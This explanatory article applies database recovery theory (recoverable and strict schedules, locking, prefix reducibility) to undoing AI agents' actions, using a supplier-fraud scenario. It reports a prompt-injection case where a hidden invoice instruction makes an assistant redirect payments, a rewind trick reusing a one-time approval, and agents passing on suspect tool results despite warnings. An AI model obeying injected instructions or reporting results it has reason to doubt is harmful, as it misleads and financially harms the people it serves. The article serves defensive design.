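# Recoverable and strict schedules as a model for rolling back an AI agent's actions

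## What does it mean to roll back an AI agent's actions?

Rolling back a computer system means returning it to an earlier state after something goes wrong. Databases do this routinely. When a payment program crashes halfway through, the database erases the completed half, and customers never see it. This works because the database controls which programs may read or overwrite unfinished results. "Recoverable schedule" and "strict schedule" are two of database theory's standards for how tight that control must be.

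AI agents now update records, pay bills and send messages, and sometimes they make mistakes or get tricked. In 2026 several research groups proposed handling these failures the way databases do, by treating an agent's work as a transaction that can be cancelled if it turns out badly. How well this can work depends on what the agent has touched and on what "roll back" means, since people use the term in at least three ways.

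### Agents, tool calls and effects

The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, usefully defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling other software. The AI system here is a large language model, a program that only produces text, so a second program, the harness, connects it to the tools. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling such agents, describes how the two work in a loop. The harness gives the model its task and the history so far. The model then either makes a tool call, which is a single request to outside software, or ends the task. After each call, the harness adds the result to the history and repeats the loop. Asked to "execute the bank transfer that I emailed Alice about", an agent would call an email tool to find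 the message and then a banking tool to move the money.

Only the second of those calls changes anything outside the agent, and that change is its effect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) counts every tool call as a real-world side effect that may be irreversible. That seems too broad for recovery, since reading an email leaves nothing to undo. But the reading still matters, because the agent acts on what it has read.

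Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% of them appeared irreversible. The standard example is an email to a customer. This figure may not hold for other kinds of work, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where undoing things is unusually easy. Claude also judged each call in isolation, without the context of the longer task. Even if few calls are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include one. If irreversible calls fell at random, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. They surely don't fall at random, so the true figure will differ.

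### Transactions, commit and abort

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced the idea of a transaction to contract law, where the parties negotiate and then make a deal that binds all of them or none. A database transaction is a group of operations that either all take effect or none do.

When a bank customer moves $100 from an account holding $1,000 to one holding $200, the program has to write two new balances, first $900 in the first account and then $300 in the second. If the machine fails between the two writes, the accounts total $1,100 instead of $1,200, even though neither write was wrong.

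So the programmer puts both writes into one transaction, which either commits, making both permanent, or aborts, undoing both. In the example, the transfer had not committed when the machine failed, so the database aborts it on restart. It restores the first account to $1,000, the value it had saved from just before the write. The customer then tries the transfer again.

A database can cancel a transaction's work until the transaction commits. Committing guarantees that the database will never cancel that work, and people start to rely on the result. A cash machine should not pay out until the withdrawal has committed, because the bank cannot take back the cash by aborting the transaction. Gray classed cash dispensers with airplane wings as devices whose actions nobody can undo. When a committed transaction turns out to be wrong, it stays on the books and a further transaction corrects it.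 For example, Gray wrote that an employer who has underpaid someone corrects the error with a second payment for the difference.

Two papers differ on when an agent's work commits. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) treats the agent's whole task as the unit. The task commits only if its result satisfies the task's conditions, and otherwise the system rolls back the intermediate effects or compensates for them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also groups a task's work into one transaction, but it defines commit separately for each effect. An effect commits when it becomes durable or visible to outsiders and the agent's software can no longer take it back automatically. For example, an edit to a scratch copy of a file commits when the system moves it into the real workspace, and an email commits when it is sent.

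Ordinary agents fit that definition awkwardly. Chen and colleagues point out that today's harnesses typically check each tool call separately and then run it directly on the real system. In their terms, every such call commits on its own, seconds after the model asks for it. By the time anyone objects to the task as a whole, no open transaction is left to abort. An agent has a task-sized transaction only if somebody has built one around it. Even then, part of the work won't abort, which Sun and colleagues concede by including compensation in their definition.

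### Three operations with one name

In a database, an abort undoes unfinished work. The system has kept the old values and controlled which other transactions could read the new ones, so it can leave the database as if the work had never begun.

People also use "rollback" to mean repairing finished work, which is a different job. Liu and Hao, who study databases under attack, note that ordinary recovery never undoes a committed transaction, and that a commit doesn't guarantee that the effects are desirable. A commit records that a program ended normally, and a program can end normally after paying the wrong person. Whoever makes the repair has to work out what was wrong, find the later work that relied on it, and issue corrections, all while business continues.

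The third operation restores the agent's own files and memory. The undo buttons in agent products do this, with documented limits. *Rewind sessions for agents*, a documentation page for Google's agent-building kit, explains that after a rewind the system leaves the cancelled requests out of what it sends the model, so the model "effectively forgets" them. The developer is responsible for restoring any external systems. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, can restore the conversation and undo edits made with its own file-editing tools. It does not restore files that the agent changed by running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or, in most cases, undo edits by the helper agents it starts.

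After a user rewinds, the agent may therefore have no record of a payment it has already sent. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. The harness restores it to a point before the transfer, and the agent pays again with a new reference number. Because the number is new, the bank has no reason to suspect a duplicate, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

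### What goes wrong, and when anybody notices

Databases handle crashes better than any other trigger for rollback. Gray's ideal component was "fail-fast", meaning that it either works correctly or detects its own failure and does nothing. A crashed program comes close to that because it has stopped, operators can see that it has stopped, and its current transaction is still open.

The other triggers occur while the agent keeps running. It may make an honest mistake, such as copying the wrong account number. Clerks made such mistakes long before agents existed, and Gray estimated that at least one in a hundred transactions fail because of data-entry or authorization errors. An outsider may also manipulate the agent. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes a prompt injection attack in which the attacker hides an instruction inside an ordinary-looking invoice. The AI assistant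 that processes the invoice follows the instruction and replaces the vendor's bank account with the attacker's, so the company pays the attacker.

A user may also abuse rollback with an agent that does exactly what it is asked. Zheng and colleagues imagine an employee who gets a manager's one-time approval to delete one customer's data and has the agent delete it. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and has it delete a different customer's data with the same approval. The researchers tried this twice against a simulated service that kept no list of used approvals, and it worked both times.

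The software doesn't register a failure in any of these cases. Each tool call returns a success message, and the transaction, if there is one, commits. Somebody has to notice the problem, and the time this takes is the detection delay. It is close to zero for a crash but can be days for a mistake, a manipulation or a misuse. Better detectors may not shorten it much. Liu and Jajodia's *Multi-Phase Damage Confinement in Database Systems for Intrusion Tolerance* states that accurate detection usually requires a relatively long delay.

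A person who approves every action can catch a bad one before it happens. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any such approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, so they were still watching, but they were catching errors in progress or afterwards.

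The delay does harm in two ways. Other work uses the wrong value, so the error spreads. The effects also become harder to reverse, as they do with fraudulent money transfers. In its yearly count of internet crime, the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the FBI tells victims of such transfers that "time is of the essence". In 2025 the bureau's recovery team asked banks to freeze funds in 3,900 incidents with $1.16 billion at stake, and the banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. In one case home buyers had wired over $449,000 to an impostor, and the whole sum was still in the receiving account when the team called.

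The 58% probably overstates how much money is recovered, because it covers only the cases that the team took up, and frozen money has not yet been returned. The $679 million is about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the bureau that year.

### The supplier example

The FBI (2024) uses "business email compromise" to mean fraud against people who make legitimate transfers, typically by a criminal who has got into a genuine email account. Victims reported losing $3.05 billion to this fraud in 2025, about $123,000 per complaint. It is a good test for rollback because a single false message causes several different kinds of effects.

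Imagine a company that has handed its accounts work to two agents. An email arrives, apparently from a long-standing supplier, with new bank details. A criminal wrote it. Then:

1. Agent A replaces the supplier's bank details in the company's records.
2. Agent A pays an outstanding invoice, using the new details.
3. Agent A emails the supplier to confirm the payment.
4. Agent B, which handles the coming months, reads the record and schedules further payments to the same account.

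Nothing crashed and every tool call succeeded, but a check only now finds that the new payment details came from a fraudulent message. The FBI advises businesses never to change payment details without verifying the change with the intended recipient. One phone call would have prevented this, but nobody made it. The clean-up is much the same whether Agent A fell for a plausible lie or obeyed a hidden instruction.

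Which of these steps could a database-style abort remove?

Rewinding Agent A to a checkpoint from that morning would remove none of them and would only erase the agent's memory of the fraud. An abort is more likely to work, but its chances vary by step. The bank details are in the company's own database, which may still have the old value. The invoice payment is in an account at a bank that the company does not run. The confirmation is in the supplier's inbox, where someone may have read it. Agent B's payments are still in the company's queue, so they look easy to cancel, as long as someone knows they depend on what Agent A wrote.

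Even for the bank details, recovery depends on timing. If Agent A's whole task is a single transaction that is still open when the check comes back, the database can abort it and restore the old details. If the task has committed, the database can no longer abort it, and the company can only repair the damage. If Agent B read the new details before Agent A committed, aborting Agent A's work leaves Agent B with a schedule of payments to an account that, according to the database, was never on record. If Agent B has already committed that schedule, the database cannot abort it without breaking its guarantee that committed work is permanent.

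## How do recoverable and strict schedules make an abort safe?

Aborting a transaction is easy when nothing else is running, because the database only has to restore the old values. Concurrent transactions make it harder. One may already have read a value that the abort will remove, as Agent B did when it scheduled payments to the criminal's account. Another may have overwritten that value.

In *The Problem*, the opening chapter of their textbook on concurrency control and recovery, Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987) describe two effects of a transaction. It changes data, and it influences other transactions that read the changed data. An abort has to remove both effects, so the database must restore the old values and abort the readers. Recoverable schedules keep it possible to abort the readers. Cascadeless schedules make that unnecessary, and strict schedules do the same while also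 making it simple to restore the old values.

### How to write a schedule down

A schedule lists operations in the order the database executes them. In the usual notation, r1(x) means that transaction T1 reads item x, and w1(x) means that T1 writes it. An item can be a single field of a record or anything larger. When the value matters, w1(x, 2) means that T1 writes 2 into x. T1 commits with c1 and aborts with a1. Every transaction ends by committing or aborting, and it is active until then.

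If each agent's task in the supplier example is one transaction, then x could be the supplier's bank details and y the list of scheduled payments. Agent A's change to the details is w1(x). Agent B's work is r2(x) followed by w2(y).

All the definitions rest on the idea of one transaction reading from another. T2 reads x from T1 if it meets three conditions:

1. T2 reads x after T1 has written it.
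2. T1 has not aborted before T2 reads x.
3. If any other transaction wrote x between T1's write and T2's read, it aborted before the read.

In other words, T1 wrote the value that T2 reads. The definition doesn't depend on what T2 then does with the value. *Serializability Theory*, the textbook's second chapter, assumes that anything a transaction writes may depend on everything it has already read. This assumption is cautious for an ordinary program, which may read a value and never use it, but it seems about right for an agent, since the harness includes the result of every earlier tool call in the model's input.

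### Recoverable schedules

Suppose that x and y both start at 1. T1 writes 2 into x. T2 reads x, adds one and stores the result in y:

w1(x, 2) r2(x) w2(y, 3)

T2 has now read from T1, and both are still active. Whether the database can handle an abort depends on how the two transactions end.

| Ending | Final values | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| c2, then a1 | x = 1, and no acceptable value for y | No |
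| c2, then c1 | x = 2, y = 3 | No, although no harm resulted |
| a1, then a2 | x = 1, y = 1 | Yes, but T1's abort forced T2's |
| c1, then c2 | x = 2, y = 3 | Yes |

The first ending is the bad one because, as Bernstein and his co-authors point out, it leaves the database with no acceptable way to handle T2. When T1 aborts, the database restores x to 1. If it leaves y at 3, then y depends on a value of x that has been undone, when T2 should have read 1 and written 2. If it undoes T2 instead, it violates the guarantee that a committed transaction is permanent.

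The mistake was committing T2 too early. A schedule is recoverable if each transaction commits only after every other transaction it read from has committed. The first two endings break this rule at c2, while T1 is still active. In the second ending T1 happens to commit, so nothing goes wrong, but until then the database had no safe way to abort it.

The remedy is for the database to delay T2's commit until T1 has ended. If T1 commits, T2 can commit too. If T1 aborts, the database can still abort T2 because T2 has not yet committed.

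### Cascading aborts

Database theorists call the forced abort in the third ending a cascading abort. Recoverability allows cascading aborts and even relies on them, since aborting T2 is the only way to keep the schedule recoverable once T1 has aborted. If a third transaction had read y from T2, it would have to abort too, as would any transaction that had read from it.

The textbook gives two objections to allowing cascades. The first is that the database has to track which transactions have read from which others. The second, more serious objection is that nothing limits the size of a cascade, so a single abort can undo a lot of work that contained no error of its own. If agents share files, cancelling one task could mean cancelling every task that had read its drafts.

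A cascadeless schedule avoids this by banning dirty reads. Each transaction may read only values that committed transactions wrote, or values that it wrote itself. In the example, the database makes T2's read wait until T1 has ended. If T1 aborts, the result is:

w1(x, 2) a1 r2(x) w2(y, 2) c2

T2 reads the restored value, 1, and correctly writes 2. If T1 commits instead, T2 reads 2 and writes 3. In both cases, T2 reads only a value that the database won't later have to undo because T1 aborts.

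### Why a ban on dirty reads is not enough

Even if no transaction can read unfinished work, a transaction can still overwrite it, which interferes with the usual way of undoing a write. Preventing those reads therefore doesn't ensure that every transaction can abort cleanly.

Many databases undo a write by restoring its before image, the value that the item had just before the write. Suppose that x starts at 1 and two transactions write to it and then abort:

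w1(x, 2) w2(x, 3) a1 a2

The before image of T1's write is 1, and the before image of T2's write is 2. Since both transactions aborted, x should end at 1.

When T1 aborts, the database could restore T1's before image and set x to 1, but that would wrongly erase the 3 written by T2, which is still active. Alternatively, the database could detect T2's write and leave x at 3. Either way, when T2 aborts, the database restores T2's before image and sets x to 2, a value from a transaction that never committed. This happens even though the schedule is cascadeless, since no transaction reads anything in it.

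The damage can be worse if T2 commits. Weikum and Vossen (2002), in *Transactional Information Systems*, include this case among their examples of schedules that avoid cascading aborts:

w1(x, 2) w2(x, 3) c2 a1

Restoring T1's before image sets x back to 1 and erases T2's committed value. Suppose the supplier really has moved banks, and a clerk types the genuine new details over the fraudulent ones while Agent A's task is still open. Aborting the task would restore the details from before either change, and the clerk's correction would be lost even though the database had confirmed it.

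A strict schedule rules out both cases because no transaction reads or overwrites an item until the transaction that last wrote it has committed or aborted.

This makes before images reliable. When T1 writes x, every earlier writer of x has already ended, so the value the database saves is committed. Until T1 ends, no other transaction can overwrite x, so restoring the saved value can't erase another transaction's write. No other transaction can read x either, so none has to abort along with T1.

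If the database aborts an active transaction in a strict schedule and restores the transaction's before images, starting with the latest write, every item has the value it would have had if the transaction's operations had not been in the schedule. No other transaction has to abort, and no committed write is lost.

The guarantee ends when the transaction commits. It also covers only influence that passes through the database's own reads and writes, so it doesn't cover, for example, a person who has already read the transaction's output on a screen.

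*The Problem* describes recoverability as necessary for a read or a commit to mean what it should. Strictness is a further, practical choice that simplifies aborts. Without it, a database that kept fuller records could still work out that x should be 1 in the example above, but a strict database only has to restore the value it saved.

The 1992 standard for SQL, the main database language, had the same gap. It defined four levels of isolation by listing unwanted events that each level excludes. The list included dirty reads but not dirty writes, which are overwrites of uncommitted values. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) pointed out that only the highest level ruled out dirty writes, and recommended that all four should.

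They also showed that dirty writes can do harm when nothing aborts. Suppose that x and y must always be equal. T1 sets both to 1 and T2 sets both to 2, but T2 does all its work between T1's two writes:

w1(x, 1) w2(x, 2) w2(y, 2) c2 w1(y, 1) c1

Both transactions commit, and x ends at 2 while y ends at 1.

Lock-based products were already safer than the standard required. According to Berenson and colleagues, even the weakest locking systems prevented dirty writes, because their recovery would have failed otherwise. The weakest lock-based level allows dirty reads but not dirty writes, so the two bans are separate. A guarantee of "no dirty reads" ensures only a cascadeless schedule, which may still contain dirty writes.

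### How the classes fit together

Every strict schedule is cascadeless, and every cascadeless schedule is recoverable. *Serializability Theory* proves both, using definitions it credits to earlier work by Hadzilacos.

Every strict schedule is also cascadeless. If T2 reads x from T1 in a strict schedule, T1 wrote x before the read, so strictness requires that T1 had committed or aborted by then. If T1 had aborted, T2 would not count as reading from it. T1 had therefore committed before the read, as a cascadeless schedule requires.

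A cascadeless schedule is not always strict. For example, w1(x, 2) w2(x, 3) a1 a2 is cascadeless because it contains no reads, but it is not strict because T2 overwrites x while T1 is active.

For the second part, T2 can read from T1 in a cascadeless schedule only after T1 commits. If T2 later commits, that commit comes after the read, because a commit is always a transaction's last operation. So T1 commits before T2, as recoverability requires.

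Not every recoverable schedule is cascadeless. The schedule w1(x, 2) r2(x) w2(y, 3) c1 c2 is recoverable because T1 commits before T2, but it is not cascadeless because T2 reads x before T1 commits.

### Serializability is a separate property

Serializability, rather than any of these classes, guarantees that transactions running at the same time will produce sensible results. A schedule is serializable if its committed transactions have the same effect as if they had run one at a time, in some order.

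The textbook's example of a lost bank deposit makes the difference clear, because the schedule turns out to be strict. An account holds $1,000. One customer deposits $100 in it while another deposits $100,000. The bank runs each deposit as a transaction that reads the balance, adds the deposit and writes the total:

1. T1 reads $1,000.
2. T2 reads $1,000.
3. T2 writes $101,000 and commits.
4. T1 writes $1,100 and commits.

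T1 overwrote the balance only after T2 had committed, so the schedule is strict. The database could have aborted either transaction cleanly at any point before its commit. But the account should hold $101,100, and the second customer's $100,000 is missing. Two agents could lose an edit to a shared document in the same way if both read it and then each saved its own edited copy.

A schedule can also be serializable without being recoverable. The sequence w1(x, 2) r2(x) w2(y, 3) c2 c1 has the same effect as running T1 and then T2, but T2 commits before T1, whose write it has read. For this reason, Hadzilacos (1988) argued in *A theory of reliability in database systems* that serializability is not an adequate standard when failures are common, and proposed a theory that treats recoverability as a separate requirement.

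The deposit disappeared because T2 changed a balance that T1 had read and was still using. This cannot happen in a rigorous schedule, which is a strict schedule where a transaction also cannot overwrite an item until every other transaction that has read it has ended. Weikum and Vossen show that every rigorous schedule is serializable. Its transactions can be treated as if they ran one at a time in the order they committed. Breitbart, Georgakopoulos and colleagues (1991), in *On rigorous transaction scheduling*, valued this because it simplifies coordinating transactions that span several databases.

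### How locks enforce strictness

A database has to enforce these rules while transactions are running, when their next operations are still unknown. Most databases do this with locks. A transaction must get a read lock on an item before reading it and a write lock before writing it. Several transactions can hold read locks on the same item at once, but a transaction can hold a write lock only if no other transaction has a lock on that item. If a requested lock conflicts with one already held, the requesting transaction has to wait.

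Locking alone does not make a schedule serializable, because a transaction could release one lock, let other transactions change data, and then acquire another lock. *Two Phase Locking*, the textbook's third chapter, describes the standard rule against this, which forbids a transaction from acquiring any lock after it has released one. Each transaction therefore collects locks in one phase and releases them in the next. The proof is by contradiction. If a schedule were not serializable, its transactions' conflicts would form a circle in which each transaction had to come before the next. Following the locks around the circle would then show that some transaction had released a lock before acquiring another, which the rule forbids.

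Basic two-phase locking does not guarantee a strict schedule. T1 could take all the locks it needs, write x, and release its lock on x before it finishes. T2 could then read x, and T1 could abort afterward.

Strict two-phase locking closes this gap by making each transaction keep its locks until it ends. In the first example, it works like this:

1. T1 gets a write lock on x and changes it from 1 to 2.
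2. T2 asks for a read lock on x, and the database makes it wait.
3. T1 aborts. The database restores x to 1 and only then releases T1's lock.
4. T2 gets its read lock, reads 1 and writes 2 into y.

In step 3, the database must remove T1's write before it releases the lock. If it released the lock as soon as T1 asked to abort, T2 could read the 2 before the database had removed it. The schedule is strict because any other transaction needs a lock that conflicts with T1's write lock to read or write x, and T1 keeps that lock until it has fully committed or aborted.

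Textbooks define "strict" two-phase locking differently. In *Two Phase Locking*, a strict scheduler holds all of a transaction's locks until the transaction ends, although the chapter notes that strictness requires this only of write locks. Weikum and Vossen call locking "strict" when a transaction holds its write locks to the end and "strong" when it holds its read locks too. Holding the write locks to the end gives strict schedules, which the two-phase rule also makes serializable, while holding all the locks gives rigorous schedules.

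Locks make transactions wait, and sometimes two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds. Neither can continue, so the database aborts one of them. Strict locking makes this abort safe, so the database can do it routinely and run the aborted transaction again.

If Agent A's whole task had run under strict two-phase locking, Agent B would have had to wait until the task ended to read the supplier's bank details. If the task had aborted, Agent B would have read the old details and scheduled its payments to the right account. If the task had committed, Agent B would have made the same mistake later.

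### Testing a schedule by writing out the undo steps

Strictness is easy to enforce, but some schedules that violate it are still correct. Prefix reducibility is a more precise test. It treats undo operations as ordinary operations, so the methods for checking other schedules also work on schedules that contain aborts.

Weikum and Vossen begin by expanding the schedule. They replace each abort with the steps that undo the transaction's writes, in reverse order, followed by a commit. Transactions that are still active get the same treatment at the end of the schedule, as they would after a crash. If u1(x) stands for the step that undoes w1(x), then the schedule w1(x) w2(x) a2 a1 becomes:

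w1(x) w2(x) u2(x) c2 u1(x) c1

The tester then tries to simplify the result. For a schedule written as a plain list, there are three rules:

- Swap two neighbouring operations of different transactions if they don't conflict. Two operations conflict if they use the same item and at least one of them changes it.
- Delete a write and its undo step if they are next to each other.
- Delete a read if the transaction that made it did not commit in the original schedule.

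If this leaves the committed transactions running one after another, with no trace of the others' reads and writes, the schedule is reducible.

The expanded schedule above passes the test. The steps w2(x) and u2(x) are adjacent, so the tester deletes them. Only T2's commit then separates w1(x) from u1(x). The tester swaps that commit out of the way and deletes those two steps as well, leaving only the commits.

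If T1 aborts first, the expansion is different:

w1(x) w2(x) u1(x) c1 u2(x) c2

Here neither write is next to its own undo step. All four steps change x, so the tester can't move any of them past another to bring a write and its undo step together. These are the same two aborts that left x at 2 instead of 1.

A schedule is prefix reducible only if every prefix of it is reducible. This matters because a database can crash at any moment. For example, w1(x) w2(x) c2 c1 contains no aborts and is reducible as a whole. But if the machine fails just after c2, the database has to undo T1's write to x after T2 has overwritten it and committed, so the prefix w1(x) w2(x) c2 is not reducible.

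Weikum and Vossen apply the test to sixteen small schedules. In each, T1 writes x and T2 reads or overwrites it before T1 has ended, so none of the schedules is strict, but nine pass. Among the schedules where T2 reads x, the three that fail are exactly the unrecoverable ones, in which T2 commits without T1 having committed first. Among those where T2 overwrites x, the four that fail are the ones in which T1 aborts first or T2 commits first.

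Overwriting uncommitted values is therefore safe as long as the database commits the transactions in the order in which they wrote and aborts them in the reverse order. Weikum and Vossen prove that a schedule is prefix reducible exactly when it satisfies this condition and is also recoverable and serializable. So this one test covers both safe aborts and correct results. Alonso, Agrawal and El Abbadi (1993) observed that researchers had generally treated these as unrelated problems, with standards that nobody could compare.

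A database could use this extra freedom, but it would have to track every overlapping write, delay some commits and sometimes force other transactions to abort. Weikum and Vossen consider strictness the most practical of the conditions and recommend strict two-phase locking, which produces only prefix reducible schedules.

The test also assumes that every write has an undo step. *Concurrency Control and Recovery in Transactional Process Management* (Schuldt, Alonso and Schek, 1999) extended the theory to business processes in which some steps cannot be undone. In its example, a factory must not start making a new part until the design has passed testing, because the process has no step that reverses manufacturing.

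## Which assumptions of the database model fail for agents?

A strict schedule guarantees a clean abort only if five assumptions hold. Transactions must influence each other only through reads and writes that the database controls, and every operation must go through the database. Errors must be detected before the commit, a component that fails must stop running, and each transaction must be correct when it runs alone. Agents strain all five assumptions, though engineering can restore some of them.

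### Influence outside the database

In the textbook model, transactions may influence each other only through the database. They can therefore exchange messages only if the database stores the messages, so sending one counts as a write and receiving one counts as a read.

Under the heading "Terminal I/O", Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman describe how a database can miss a dependency between two transactions. Transaction T1 displays a result on a screen before it commits. A user reads the result and types something into transaction T2 because of it. Then T1 aborts. T2 now depends on a cancelled result, so it should abort too, but the database has no record of the dependency because it arose from what the user read on the screen.

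Writing out the schedule doesn't help. Suppose T1 displayed the new value of x, and the user's input led T2 to write y:

w1(x, 2) w2(y, 3) c2 a1

This schedule is strict because T2 never reads or writes x. The database restores x correctly, but y still depends on the value that was removed. If the schedule had included the user's reading of x as r2(x), it would have been unrecoverable.

According to the textbook, the user is at fault for trusting any output before the screen shows that T1 has committed. The database can also hold the output back until T1 commits, unless T1 needs the user's reply to continue.

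That is reasonable for a clerk at a terminal, but someone who receives an email from an agent gets no commit notice and probably doesn't know that a transaction exists. In the supplier example, the real supplier may read Agent A's confirmation, mark the invoice as paid and ship the next order. If the company then aborts Agent A's task, its database can restore the old bank details but has no record that a shipment now depends on the email.

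Web services create the same problem. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wraps agents' tool calls in transactions. In one example, an agent booking a trip reserves the hotel immediately because it can cancel later. But the hotel receives the reservation before the agent's task commits, and it might turn away another guest in the meantime. Atomix can stop the transactions under its control from relying on unfinished work, but it cannot undo what outsiders have already seen.

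An agent's decision can also depend on information outside the database. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that checks the stock level, a vendor's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval before it proposes an order. Only the stock level is in the database. A database lock cannot stop the issuer from withdrawing the certificate after the agent has read it. The schedule can then be serializable even though the company should not place the order.

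Links between an operator's own agents are easier to control. If the agents exchange messages and drafts through a shared store that controls access, these links become ordinary reads and writes. Sun and colleagues point out that agents can also interfere with each other through prompts, memory and shared limits on tool use, so the store would have to cover those too. An operator can therefore make this assumption hold among its own agents, but it fails outright for outside people and services.

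### Operations that bypass the database

The database must also handle every operation the agent itself performs. This is hard to ensure when the agent has a shell as well as a set of controlled tools, because it may be able to change the same thing through either one.

Suppose a transaction system manages access to x, a setting in a file. x starts at 1, and T1 changes it to 2. Another agent then runs a script that writes 3 straight into the file without taking a lock. If T1 aborts, the system restores the 1 and erases the script's 3. If the second agent's task aborts, the system cannot undo the script's write because it has no before image for it. A script that only reads x can also do harm if it copies the 2 somewhere else before T1 aborts.

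A single uncontrolled path can break the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on no other transaction having read or overwritten x. A system that handles 99% of operations cannot ensure this for any item that the other 1% might touch. Permissions limit the damage to what the uncontrolled path can reach. A script confined to a scratch folder leaves the guarantee intact everywhere else, while an unrestricted shell may reach almost everything on the machine.

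Chen and colleagues make complete coverage a formal rule in Cordon. The system must include every operation with side effects in the transaction before it commits, or else record a violation. Cordon rejects or flags tools that cannot describe what they will change, and it does not offer ordinary rollback for changes made through unsupported channels.

Cordon runs shell commands in a temporary copy of the workspace, with network access off by default, and then checks which files changed. In one test, an agent ran a routine-looking helper command that also added data to a sensitive configuration file for remote logins. The tool call didn't show this change, but Cordon found it in the copy and blocked it before it reached the real file.

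Even if every call passes through the system, rollback can still fail if the system misclassifies what a call does. A database operation names the item it reads or writes, whereas a tool call may name only a script to run. Atomix relies on a small piece of code for each tool, called an adapter, to identify what the tool touches and whether its effects are reversible. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which the system should have stopped an email because the task was going to abort. No emails went out when they were classified correctly, but 300 did when the researchers misclassified them on purpose.

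An operator can restore this assumption on its own machines if it is willing to refuse some tools, but it cannot control what other organisations do. For example, a company can control the payment request it sends to its bank, but not how the bank handles it.

### Commit time and detection time

If a task contains an error, the database can abort it only if somebody discovers the error before the task commits, and strictness does not affect when somebody discovers it.

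Suppose Agent A's task runs under strict two-phase locking and commits at 9:00. At 9:05 Agent B reads the new bank details, schedules its payments and commits. At 13:00 a check reveals the fraud.

Both agents read only committed data, so the schedule is strict, but the company still has to repair the damage because it can no longer abort the change to the bank details. The database may still have the old details in a log, but restoring them now would override a committed change. It would also leave Agent B's payments in place and might erase a genuine correction that someone had made since.

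An agent's errors can go unnoticed for much longer than four hours. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over about eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks, which kept passing during most of the incidents. About 70% of the failures were found by a person who saw something wrong in the output.

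In the 13-hour incident, the agent saved notes in a file that the system happened to use as a control file. From then on, every reply to the user was blank, although each component worked as designed.

These delays are probably not typical of agent failures. Wu included only incidents that the automated checks missed at first, and many involved missing or misleading output rather than a harmful action. However, the list leaves out failures that nobody has found yet. Ordinary tool calls commit within seconds, so even the shortest of these delays would rule out an abort.

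An operator can try to detect errors sooner. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them. The checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 from recurring. Automated checks therefore seem much better at catching familiar errors than new ones.

The operator can also commit later, but this helps only if something exposes the error during the wait. Keeping Agent A's task open until 13:00 would have worked because a check was due then, but it would also have made every other transaction that needed the bank details wait four hours. So engineering can make this assumption hold only for errors that a check can find within a tolerable delay.

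### Components that stop when they fail

A fail-fast program usually stops while its transaction is still open. It checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and signals a failure as soon as it finds an error (Gray, 1985, *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*). A database researcher interviewed in ACM Queue summarized the approach as "don't blunder forward if you're not sure what you're doing" and compared it to the medical principle of doing no harm.

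Agents often carry on after a tool call goes wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and made one tool call go wrong in most of the trials. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%, they did so only 58.8% of the time. The 58.8% figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had not introduced a fault. Asking the agents to check each result made no difference.

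The models included DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer agents may notice more. But noticing a problem doesn't always make an agent stop. In tests from *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents received a warning that a tool's result was suspect but still reported that result as their answer in 64.4% of runs, and many of them mentioned the warning.

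The same paper shows that the harness, the software around the agent, can stop some wrong answers. When a quarter of the tool results were faulty, an unguarded agent gave wrong answers about 25% of the time. With a guard in the harness that could withhold an answer, the agent answered 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong. This is close to what Gray wanted, except that the harness does the stopping instead of the agent, and a third of the tasks go unanswered.

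Gray also relied on most software faults being temporary. In one set of error logs, only one fault in 132 happened again when a second copy of the program retried the operation. Aborting and retrying therefore often solved the problem completely. This is unlikely to work for an agent that has fallen for a fraudulent email, because the agent will start its second attempt by reading the same email.

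### Transactions that are correct on their own

A serializable schedule gives the right result only if the one-at-a-time run it matches does, and the theory assumes that such a run does.

The argument starts with a database in a consistent state, meaning one that obeys rules set by its designer, such as a rule that a recorded total must equal the sum of the account balances. Each transaction, run alone, takes the database from one consistent state to another. A series of transactions therefore does the same, and so does any serializable schedule. If one transaction breaks the rules, the argument fails at that step, and later transactions may start from an inconsistent state.

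Agent A's mistake is harder to catch because it doesn't break any of the database's rules. The criminal's account number is in the right format, the company's books still balance after the payment, and no rule covers who owns the account. Agent A would have made the same payment if it had been the only program running.

A bank can test a transfer program before running it a million times, but an agent works out each transaction as it goes, so there is no fixed program to test. In Kraishan's trials, two runs of the same task with no injected fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Some of those differences may have been harmless, but they make it hard to establish in advance that an agent's work will be correct.

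Checking each step separately doesn't solve this either. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they can leak the key.

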